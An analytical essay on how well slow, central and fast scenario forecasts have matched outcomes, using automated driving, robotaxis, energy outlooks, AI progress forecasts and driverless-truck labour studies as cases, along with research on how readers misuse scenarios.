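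The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) handled this better but gave no probabilities. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score each scenario from 1 to 5 on separate abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction and physical manipulation, and add two variants to each. In "Digital Only AI", a variant of continued progress, robots lag behind, and in "Forgetful AI" the weak point is memory. "Superintelligence" is a variant of accelerating progress, so the top of the range is subdivided, unlike in LEAP.

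The experts the OECD team interviewed had low confidence in their own ability to predict AI progress to 2030. The paper concludes that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios, and it withholds probabilities because of the uncertainty, which is the argument from deep uncertainty again. But a wide probability distribution can express low confidence. If a government learns only that everything from a plateau to machines that broadly surpass humans is "plausible", it can't tell whether to spend more on preparing for one than for the other. With weights of 25% each, it would at least know to take all four seriously. If the experts would have objected to 25% for a plateau, the paper could have reported that objection as further information.

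The lack of probabilities matters more as the OECD paper ages. Its evidence stops in October 2025, and in the "stalls" scenario the most advanced systems stay roughly as capable as they were then. METR's results from spring 2026 show AI systems doing longer tasks than they could in 2025. Progress could still stall at this higher level, but the OECD gave readers no initial probability of a stall to revise.

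## How often does the outcome fall between slow and fast?

In automated driving, the outcome has not often fallen between the slow and fast scenarios so far. British sales in 2025 were below the lowest figure in the government's forecast, and the events forecast for Europe and Australia had not happened by their central dates. Three cases are too few to measure how often outcomes fall within the forecast range, but energy forecasters have decades of old ranges to check, and those were also too narrow. Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Wind power became cheap faster than experts predicted, and many AI forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred.

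### Driving ranges that have come due

Of the ranges for automated driving, these three had a date or figure that readers could check by early December 2026:

| What the authors forecast | Vintage | Slow or low | Central | Fast or high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK sales of Level 3 to 5 cars in 2025 | 2020 | 19,000 | 44,000 | 220,000 | None |
| Level 3 at 1% of new cars in the EU and UK | 2023 | 2030 | 2025 | Before 2025 | Not reached |
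| Level 4 on sale in Australia | 2021 | 2031 | 2026 | No earlier date | Not on sale |

For 2025, Connected Places Catapult and its partners expected a UK market of 2.75 million new cars, with between 0.7% and 8% of them at Level 3 or above. Buyers registered about 2 million cars. None could legally drive itself, because the British government had not put any models on its list of approved self-driving vehicles. Parliament had passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024, but ministers planned to bring it fully into force only in 2027. The most similar system on sale was Ford's hands-free motorway system, which is Level 2 because the driver has to keep watching the road.

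British sales fell below even the low case, which assumed that few people would buy the cars because technical problems dragged on and many consumers distrusted them. In fact, the cars weren't on sale in Britain. The same forecast put worldwide sales at 155,000 in the low case, 355,000 in the central case and 1.84 million in the high case. Nobody publishes a full count of actual sales, but carmakers sold Level 3 only as an option on a handful of luxury models, so the total was almost certainly below the low case too.

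Duboz and colleagues had an easier task, since their baseline date for Level 3 was only two years away when they interviewed experts in 2023. Reaching 1% would have meant about 130,000 cars a year. Mercedes-Benz had offered Level 3 in Germany since 2022 and BMW since 2024, but only on expensive models and for motorways. Level 3 therefore missed its fast and baseline dates, while the slow date of 2030 is still open. The one expert who doubted that Level 3 would reach 1% before 2030 has been right so far.

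This miss also weakens the forecasts for Levels 4 and 5, which take their adoption speed from a Level 3 curve that reaches 8% of new cars in 2030. To reach 8% from less than 1% at the end of 2026, the Level 3 share would have to double more than three times in four years.

When BITRE published its Australian dates in December 2021, no fully autonomous vehicle was on sale anywhere. BITRE expected that any surprise would be a delay, and that expectation has held up better than its central date of 2026.

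Under strict scoring, one range clearly failed and two could still contain the outcome. The three results are barely independent, however, because carmakers found it slow and expensive to get self-driving features approved and sold to private buyers, which pushed all three in the same direction.

### Robotaxis, which most of the ranges didn't count

While private buyers waited, driverless taxis spread quickly in countries the British forecasters hadn't expected to lead. In their central case, the UK accounted for 12% of world sales of Level 3 to 5 cars in 2025, although it buys only about 3% of all new cars. They expected Europe to lead, with North America close behind, because Europe had started early on testing rules and had several large premium carmakers.

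The biggest services developed in the United States and China instead. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025, or about 290,000 a week, according to *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (蕃新聞, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. That was three times as many as the year before. In September 2026 Waymo gave 357,000 rides a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

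By October, Waymo was operating 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It hopes to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Meeting the 2026 target would mean roughly doubling the fleet in ten weeks, and developers of self-driving cars have missed most of their own deadlines.

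Waymo's growth has also been uneven. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026, and its Californian rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August. In November it pulled its cars off freeways again after a ban in California, according to *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (Digital Journal, 2026). Over the summer, its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in California. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

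Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, is the leading service in China. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an article on Baidu's results, reported that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026, including some outside China, and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Waymo drove 54 million kilometres in California in the same three months. The 30 cities seem to include places where Baidu is only testing, such as London. Europe is still at the testing stage. In August Waymo was preparing to map streets in Germany and test cars there with drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

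Hardly any of this would change a forecast of car sales. Waymo's entire fleet is less than 3% of the worldwide sales in the British low case for 2025 alone. If the company does add 12,000 cars in 2027, they will be less than 0.1% of the new cars Americans buy that year. But each robotaxi gives many rides a day. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles at the start of September. Those cars gave most of the company's 51,000 daily rides in California, or more than 20 per car.

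The World Economic Forum did count robotaxis, but its range of 40 to 80 cities with large-scale services in 2035 may be too low. By September 2026 Waymo alone had about 100 cars or more in eight American metropolitan areas and was preparing to enter another dozen cities. With the Chinese services added, the total could pass 40 well before 2035. The Forum didn't define "large-scale", so nobody can settle the question. Even the number of places with service is uncertain. On the day Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities.

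The forecasters expected the technology too early in cars that people buy, and they may have expected the same technology too late in cars that people only ride in.

### Energy outlooks

Measuring coverage takes many more cases than driving can offer. Suppose an analyst publishes ten ranges that should each have an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and only six do. The analyst may be overconfident, but a calibrated analyst would get six or fewer about 12% of the time. If the cases are independent and only 60 of 100 ranges contain the outcome, luck is no longer a believable explanation.

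American energy forecasts come closest to providing a measure of how often outcomes fall between slow and fast scenarios. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook* projects dozens of prices and quantities decades ahead. It has a reference case and side cases, such as high and low oil prices or fast and slow economic growth. Each edition adds projections that researchers can later compare with what happened.

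In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) took projections from the 1980s whose target year had passed and divided each error by the uncertainty that the published high and low cases implied. Very large errors were common, though they would have been rare if the high and low cases had described the uncertainty well and errors had followed a bell curve. They concluded that an exponential curve, which falls away much more slowly than a bell curve, described the errors better.

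The two curves differ most for large errors. Under a bell curve, an error of more than three standard deviations has a probability of 0.3%. If the probability of an error larger than x is instead e^(−x), an error larger than 3 has a probability of 5%, about 18 times as high. A planner who assumes a bell curve with too small a standard deviation will treat an error that occurs in one forecast in twenty as nearly impossible.

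In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) built probability distributions from the outlook's past errors and tested them on later years they had held out. A bell curve fitted to past errors estimated uncertainty comparatively accurately across a variety of energy quantities, and it did better than the outlook's own scenarios.

They compared the methods with the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards a forecast both for being narrow and for containing the outcome. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than x, and y is the actual outcome, the score is

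the integral over x of (F(x) − 1 if x ≥ y, or F(x) − 0 if x < y)²

and a lower score is better. Suppose one analyst spreads the probability for an arrival date evenly over 2030 to 2040, and another spreads it evenly over 2025 to 2045. These are their scores for two possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Range 2030–2040 | Range 2025–2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 2045 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one if the actual date falls in the middle, and worse if the date falls outside the narrow range. Analysts therefore can't do well by publishing enormous ranges, as they could if coverage were the only test. Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored this way until someone turns them into a distribution, and the choice of distribution affects the score.

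### Why people set ranges too narrow

Part of the problem is that people overestimate how much they know. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for numerical facts, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Participants gave a range that they were, say, 80% sure contained the true answer. The ranges contained it much less often than participants expected, and in some cases were only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that is only 40% of its proper width contains the truth just 39% of the time.

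Soll and Klayman also pointed out that people whose ranges are the right width on average will still be overconfident if the width varies at random from one question to the next. Suppose half of someone's 80% ranges are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide. The narrow ones contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71%. The average falls below 80% because widening a range raises its chance of containing the truth by less than narrowing it by the same amount lowers it. The main cause of overconfidence in the experiments, however, was that people made their ranges too narrow in general.

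People did much better when researchers asked them to estimate the low and high ends separately than when they gave one range in a single step, probably because they look for different evidence for each question. Writers of slow and fast scenarios could benefit by working out each end from its own causes. Duboz and colleagues instead settled the baseline trajectory first and designed the slow and fast ones as contrasts to it.

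These experiments tested ordinary people on facts that somebody already knew, so they don't give a correction factor for experts forecasting the 2040s. Applying one mechanically can also produce impossible dates. If the European range for Level 4, 2030 to 2040, were only 40% as wide as it should be, widening it equally on both sides would give 2022 to 2047. The early half of that extension covers years that have already passed, so any widening has to go mostly on the late side.

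### Forecasts that were too slow

Wind energy researchers avoided the main weakness of the driving studies by asking for low, median and high cases with stated probabilities. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports the answers of 163 experts surveyed in 2015. In the median case, they expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on whether the turbines stood on land, on the seabed or on floating platforms. They saw a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% by then.

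Wiser, Rand and colleagues repeated the survey five years later in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021). Costs had already fallen far faster than the 2015 survey predicted, and the new estimates for 2050 were about half the old ones. The 2015 panel was large, with 163 members, but they knew the same projects and followed the same trend, so their forecasts erred in the same direction.

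AI forecasters have lately made errors in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with events. Some of the comparisons were these:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
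| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers | AI solves an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| The authors of *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

*AI 2027* describes very rapid AI progress, so it resembles a fast case more than a central one. Its revenue figure was too low, but overall AI progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which puts the outcome near the fast end of what most people considered.

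Todd's own formal forecasts came with ranges. Three of the five outcomes were inside their ranges or on track to be, and two were far above. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is no evidence of overconfidence. The size of the two misses is stronger evidence. Todd blames two mistakes. The first was forecasting halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when progress was going to follow one or the other. The second was expecting test scores to rise by equal numbers of points. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

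Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and many of them were about test scores and revenue that had surged. Forecasters who answered a survey about 2025 by the website AI Digest did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the survey in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for a test of AI research engineering were also about right. On simple computer tasks the median was 60% and the result 72.6%, and on a cybersecurity test the median was 20 points too low. None of the four medians was much too high. The forecasts were made less than a year ahead, which leaves less time for a trend to change.

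Forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. This result is closer to the record on self-driving cars than the AI test scores are. A lab can release a better model as soon as it works, but economy-wide change depends on firms reorganising, much as the spread of self-driving cars depends on regulators, factories and buyers. This doesn't explain why the wind experts were wrong, because reductions in the cost of wind power also depend on factories and supply chains. Adding a few years to every date, assuming that technologies always arrive late, would have made the wind and AI forecasts worse.

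### Setting the width from past errors

Kaack and colleagues' method can be adapted to arrival dates. It estimates uncertainty from the errors of similar past forecasts rather than from how unsure the analyst feels.

Return to the analyst who forecast in 2026 that driverless tractors would reach 1% of sales in 2033, a wait of seven years. Suppose the analyst finds nine earlier forecasts for other farm machines and divides the actual wait by the predicted one. A ratio of 2 means the machine took twice as long as forecast. In order, the ratios are

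0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 3.0

With nine values, the smallest is a rough estimate of P10, the fifth of P50 and the largest of P90. Multiplying each by seven years gives the first row below:

| Method | P10 | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors, including their average lateness | 2032 | 2036 | 2047 |
| Past errors, for the width only | 2030 | 2033 | 2041 |
| The analyst's own judgement | 2029 | 2033 | 2045 |

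The typical machine took 1.4 times as long as forecast, so the first row moves the median three years later. For the second row, the analyst divides every ratio by 1.4, which keeps the median at 2033 and uses only the spread of the ratios. The choice between the rows depends on whether machines will keep taking longer than forecast. If forecasters of farm machines have since become more cautious, correcting for the past delays would make the new date too late. The wind and AI records show that a bias can disappear or reverse.

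The calculation goes badly wrong if the analyst leaves out forecasts for machines that have not arrived. These forecasts have no final error yet, but they are the worst in the sample. Suppose two more forecasts, both from 2011, predicted a wait of five years, and neither machine is on sale in 2026. Their ratios are already 3 and still rising. With all eleven forecasts included, the median ratio rises to 1.6 and the median date to 2037. The year 2047 falls from P90 to P75, and the analyst can say only that the new P90 is later than 2047. Real examples include the predictions of mass deployment for self-driving cars that companies had missed by 2022.

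It also matters whether errors grow with the length of the forecast. In 2023 Duboz and colleagues' baseline put Level 3 two years away, but it will now take at least four. If Level 4 also slips by two years, its baseline moves from 2035 to 2037. If its 12-year wait doubles instead, the baseline moves to 2047. A single case isn't enough to tell which is right. Energy forecasters have enough cases to check, and Kaack and colleagues recommend using logarithms for prices, so that a price that doubles counts as an error of the same size as one that halves.

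The hardest choice is which past forecasts count as similar. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize. It took less than two, so the ratio of actual to expected wait was about 0.06. For Level 3 cars in Europe, the ratio is at least 2. An analyst who used both to forecast Level 4 would get a range from almost immediately to decades away. Private cars and robotaxis are each better forecast from their own record, but both records are so short that the analyst has to add cases from elsewhere. Choosing those cases is a judgement, so the width of the range still depends partly on the analyst's opinion.

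## How do readers use and misread three scenarios?

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a range even when it is the right width. An American government study of driverless trucks found that drivers would face layoffs in only one of its three scenarios, and it didn't say how likely any of the scenarios was. How much a reader worries about layoffs therefore depends on how likely they think that one scenario is.

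### Layoffs in one scenario out of three

Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, used a model of the whole American economy to estimate what would happen if long-haul trucks no longer needed drivers. Their scenarios differ in how quickly firms buy driverless trucks, not in when the trucks arrive. Year 1 is whichever year firms first buy them. In the model, firms replace a ninth of their long-haul trucks each year, and at most 81.4% of the fleet ever becomes driverless because some loads, such as hazardous materials, would probably still need a person.

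| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of new long-haul trucks after 10 years | 19% | 48% | 75% |
| Driverless share of the long-haul fleet after 30 years | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Layoffs of long-haul drivers | None | None | Up to 11,000 a year, for five years |

Americans gain in every scenario. Welfare, defined here as household consumption excluding medical costs and less a deduction for road deaths, rises by an average of $35 per person a year in the slow scenario and $69 in the fast one. Average earnings rise by $203 and $267 per worker a year, respectively.

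The layoff result comes from a simple rule:

new hiring = drivers needed this year − drivers needed last year + 10.5% of last year's drivers

The last term is the share of drivers who leave the occupation each year to retire or change jobs. Firms lay drivers off only if the number they need falls by more than 10.5% in a single year. In the fast scenario this happens for five years, starting about ten years after the first purchases.

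Waschik and colleagues put the worst year's layoffs at 1.7% of the long-haul drivers there would have been without automation. By then driverless trucks would have replaced between two-fifths and half of those drivers, so the layoffs would be about 3% of the people still doing the job. The result also depends heavily on the assumption, shared by all three scenarios, that 10.5% of drivers leave each year. If only 7% left, layoffs in the worst year of the fast scenario would roughly double. The study's only sensitivity test instead halves economic growth, which raises peak annual layoffs from 11,300 to 12,300.

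A scenario without layoffs can still have far fewer jobs. By Year 30, employment in firms that haul other companies' goods is 20% to 25% lower in all three scenarios than it would be without automation. In the fast scenario, firms hire about 23,000 long-haul drivers a year by then, compared with about 110,000 without automation.

### What a policymaker can do without a probability

Waschik and colleagues call the fast scenario "very optimistic", which suggests that they think it is unlikely, but a policymaker can't tell from the phrase whether its chance is 20% or 2%. The phrase is also confusing because the scenario is optimistic for sales and welfare but the worst of the three for drivers.

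The layoffs begin about a decade after firms start buying driverless trucks, and sales figures would show well before then whether adoption was following the fast scenario. A government could now draw up a plan to help drivers and pay for it only if sales rose that quickly. This works if the plan can be set up between the warning and the layoffs.

Waschik and colleagues think laid-off drivers could move to short-haul work. About 133,500 drivers leave short-haul work each year, 12 times the number laid off in the worst year. Their argument assumes that the short-haul jobs are near the laid-off drivers' homes and that those drivers would accept them.

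News reports turned the conditional result into a prediction. The FreightWaves headline *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks* has no condition, although the article's first sentence adds one about a fast timeline. Highways News opened by reporting that drivers would not need to lose their jobs, and mentioned only later that this applied to slow and medium adoption.

Readers can also misjudge how a forecast has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022), an updated version of the study, gives adoption rates among firms of about 95%, 60% and 30% after ten years in the fast, medium and slow scenarios, compared with 75%, 48% and 19% in the original. The fast path is the same in both versions, even though the higher figures make adoption look much faster. In the seventh year, it has converted 30.5% of the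 fleet in the first version and 24.4% in the second, which is 30.5% multiplied by the second version's ceiling of 80%. The ten-year fast figures probably differ because the first version had already applied the ceiling to its figure. The same explanation fits the medium figures but not the slow ones, since 80% of 30% is 24%, not 19%.

### What scenarios do to people's forecasts

Planners often hope that an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario will make people less sure of a single number. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts*, tested this on 68 business students. Each student saw 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets and forecast sales for the next week. One group saw only the sales. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product, written in mild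 language for one group and strong language for the other.

The researchers had invented the sales figures, which varied at random around 125 units with no trend, so the best forecast was always 125. These were the average errors:

| Forecaster | Average error in units |
|---|---|
| Students without scenarios | 16.9 |
| Students with mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Students with strong scenarios | 23.4 |
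| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

Students in every group gave too much weight to the latest week, and the scenarios made this worse. In the steadier series, for every 10 units that the last week's sales were above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units and students with scenarios raised theirs by about 15. Students with scenarios seem to have believed whichever story fitted the latest figure and ignored the other.

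The stories didn't reduce overconfidence either. Of 408 answers, 402 implied that sales varied less than they did. Yet the students who read the scenarios rated their usefulness above 4 out of 5.

The experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because its stories contained no information about the next week's sales and could only distract. Readers might learn from a real scenario about a law or a supplier they hadn't considered. But someone who read a slow and a fast story about self-driving cars just after a robotaxi crash or a successful launch could easily make the students' mistake.

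Reading one scenario can also affect how people interpret another. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues found that readers' forecasts for the worst case depended on whether they had seen the best case. The forecasts shouldn't depend on this, because each scenario describes a separate possible future.

People forecasting their own work ignore bad scenarios for a different reason. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, ran five experiments on how long people expected tasks to take. In the third, students wrote a best-case and a worst-case story about finishing a school assignment, then predicted when they would really finish:

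| | Days before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Date in the best-case story | 2.9 |
| Final prediction, including students who wrote no stories | 1.8 |
| Date in the worst-case story | 0.4 |
| Actual finish | 0.7 |

Students who had written both stories were no less optimistic than students who had written neither. The worst-case date was the most accurate, but it had no detectable effect on their predictions.

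The fourth and fifth experiments suggest that the students didn't want to believe the pessimistic story. Students wrote an optimistic or a pessimistic story about filing their own tax returns. Writing a pessimistic story didn't make their predictions later, even when they rated it plausible. Other students read these stories and predicted when the writers would file. They expected a return 22 days before the deadline after an optimistic story and 6 days before it after a pessimistic one. The first prediction was too early and the second too late, since the writers of optimistic stories actually filed about 11 days before the deadline and the writers of pessimistic ones about 13.

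By analogy, a carmaker may give too little weight to a slow scenario for its own product, while a transport ministry reading the same scenario may give it too much. The students were predicting tasks that they controlled and that had a deadline, so the analogy to companies is only tentative.

### Why the experiments disagree

According to Newby-Clark and colleagues' review of earlier work, scenarios lowered people's confidence when they wrote the scenarios themselves and raised it when researchers supplied them. In Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), one of the studies where confidence fell, people gave wider ranges. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that people find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant than supplied ones.

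Wider ranges don't imply better forecasts. In Schoemaker's study, confidence fell but accuracy didn't change. Among the other studies in the review, some found that writing scenarios made predictions more accurate and others found that it made them less accurate. Much of the conflict comes from measuring different things, since a person can become less sure of a forecast without changing it.

The analysts who write a study's scenarios may learn more about their own uncertainty than any reader will. Readers can get some of the same benefit if, before looking at the published scenarios, they write down the date they expect adoption and a story in which that date turns out wrong. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups, so that nobody can focus on one and ignore the other.

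Detail can also mislead readers by making a scenario seem more likely, as Granger Morgan and David Keith warned about energy scenarios. The best-known evidence is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a conference in 1982, they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension, though the second can't be more likely because it includes the first.

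A study that gives its fast scenario a vivid story about subsidies and falling prices may therefore make 2030 seem more probable than if it gave only the date. The forecasters in the experiment each saw only one version. A reader who sees the date and the story side by side is more likely to notice the problem.

### Mistaking a scenario for the forecast

Readers usually take the middle scenario as the forecast, whether or not it was meant as one. Sometimes they are right. BITRE, for example, calls its base case its best guess. In the European study, however, the baseline date for Level 5 is earlier than most of the interviewed experts expected.

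Researchers also take only the central case from one another's work. To model the economy without driverless trucks, Waschik and colleagues used growth of 2.4% a year from the reference case of the 2016 *Annual Energy Outlook*. That case became the "baseline" for all three of their adoption paths, so the range from slow to fast does not reflect uncertainty about growth. They did test the fast scenario with growth halved, which shows how much the growth assumption affects layoffs in that scenario.

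Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an extreme scenario as the expected path. Waschik and colleagues cite a 2017 forecast by the Center for Global Policy Solutions that a rapid transition to automated vehicles would eliminate at least 4 million American jobs. Repeating that figure without the word "rapid" turns a fast scenario into a prediction. The 4 million figure also covers all driving work, whereas Waschik and colleagues count only about 528,000 long-haul drivers.

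The best-known dispute about this mistake concerns RCP8.5, the highest of four climate pathways that modellers adopted around 2010. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Many researchers and journalists described the scenario as "business as usual". In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it was an unlikely worst case. Coal use would have to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, and warming would reach nearly 5°C, compared with about 3°C under the policies of the time. They wanted researchers to label the scenario properly, not to stop using it.

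Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for projected emissions up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway, and that the match depended on land-use emissions.

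The match up to 2020 is weak evidence for either side, because the four pathways had only begun to separate by then. The argument is about later decades, when they differ widely. Hausfather and Peters have the stronger case on coal, but a worst case is still the right scenario to use for some decisions. An engineer designing a sea wall to last a century may want to know what RCP8.5 would do to it, even without expecting that scenario to happen.

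### Plans that hold in all three cases

Some conclusions are the same in every scenario, so readers don't need probabilities to use them. In the trucking study, for-hire employment falls by 20% to 25% in all three, and only the timing differs. A careers adviser doesn't need to know which scenario will come true to tell a 20-year-old that long-haul driving may not last until they retire. But this advice depends on driverless trucks arriving, which all three scenarios assume.

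When no plan is best everywhere, a planner can look for one that never does badly. Suppose an American state must decide how many training places for long-haul drivers to fund over the next ten years. The table shows the benefit of each plan in millions of dollars, after costs:

| Plan | Slow | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every place | 10 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| Halve the places | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
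| Close the programme | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the same scenario. If adoption is fast, keeping every place loses $6 million, while closing them all would have gained $4 million, so the regret is $10 million. Halving the places is never more than $4 million worse than the best choice, so a cautious state would choose it.

This method doesn't use probabilities, but its result depends on which scenarios are included. If the planners drop the fast scenario as too unlikely, the largest regret from keeping every place falls to $1 million, and that plan becomes the preferred choice. The fast scenario therefore has as much influence on the choice as the others, even if the forecasters consider it very optimistic.

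The state could also keep every place for three years and then review the decision. This may work better than any of the three fixed plans if the planners decide in advance what would change their minds.

### Signs that show which path events are on

A useful sign has a date and a published number that differs between the scenarios. Many well-known milestones don't meet the last condition. NBER's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a set of conference slides about the trucking study, lists three milestones for driverless trucks. Gatik ran a driverless truck for Walmart on a 7.4-mile route in Arkansas in November 2021, Kodiak began deliveries on private roads in the Permian Basin in December 2024, and Aurora started between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. The dates help to fix Year 1, but all three adoption paths begin with an event like these, so the milestones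 don't show how fast sales will grow.

Falling costs can also mislead readers. According to the slides, the price of a car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, fell from $75,000 in 2015 to as little as $500 in 2025. Private buyers in Europe got no Level 4 cars over the same decade.

Sales and approvals are better signs. The dates and thresholds below come mostly from the studies and plans discussed so far:

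| Check at the end of | Sign | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Waymo's fleet | About 20,000 cars, its target | Fewer than 8,000, its target for 2026 |
| 2028 | Self-driving cars on the British government's approved list | Several models, some at ordinary prices | None |
| 2028 | Level 4 cars on sale to private buyers in the EU | Several models in the largest countries | None |
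| 2030 | Level 3 share of new cars in the EU and UK | 8% or more | 1% |
| 2034 | Driverless share of new American long-haul trucks | 75% | 19% |

The last row treats 2025 as Year 1, but the check moves later if Aurora's service was too small to count. The 2028 check on Level 4 is a judgement based on Level 3's slow climb towards 1% of European sales. If carmakers haven't put a Level 4 car on sale by the end of 2028, reaching 1% in 2030 would require a much steeper climb than Level 3's.

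A sign can change a reader's mind by a definite amount. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that Waymo would reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 if robotaxis were on a fast path, and a 20% chance if they were on a slow one. If Waymo does reach it,

new odds of fast against slow = old odds × (80% / 20%) = old odds × 4

Suppose a sign is four times as likely under the fast scenario as under the slow one. After seeing it, a reader who had thought slow three times as likely as fast would favour fast by four to three, and a reader who had thought them equally likely would favour fast by four to one. Readers can agree on how much a sign should count even if they disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

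The Waymo result should barely affect a forecast for private cars, because the two have followed such different paths. Readers should also allow for results that fit none of the scenarios. If Level 3 is still below 1% at the end of 2030, adoption will have been slower than even the slow European scenario, and it would be more sensible to make new scenarios than to choose the nearest old one.
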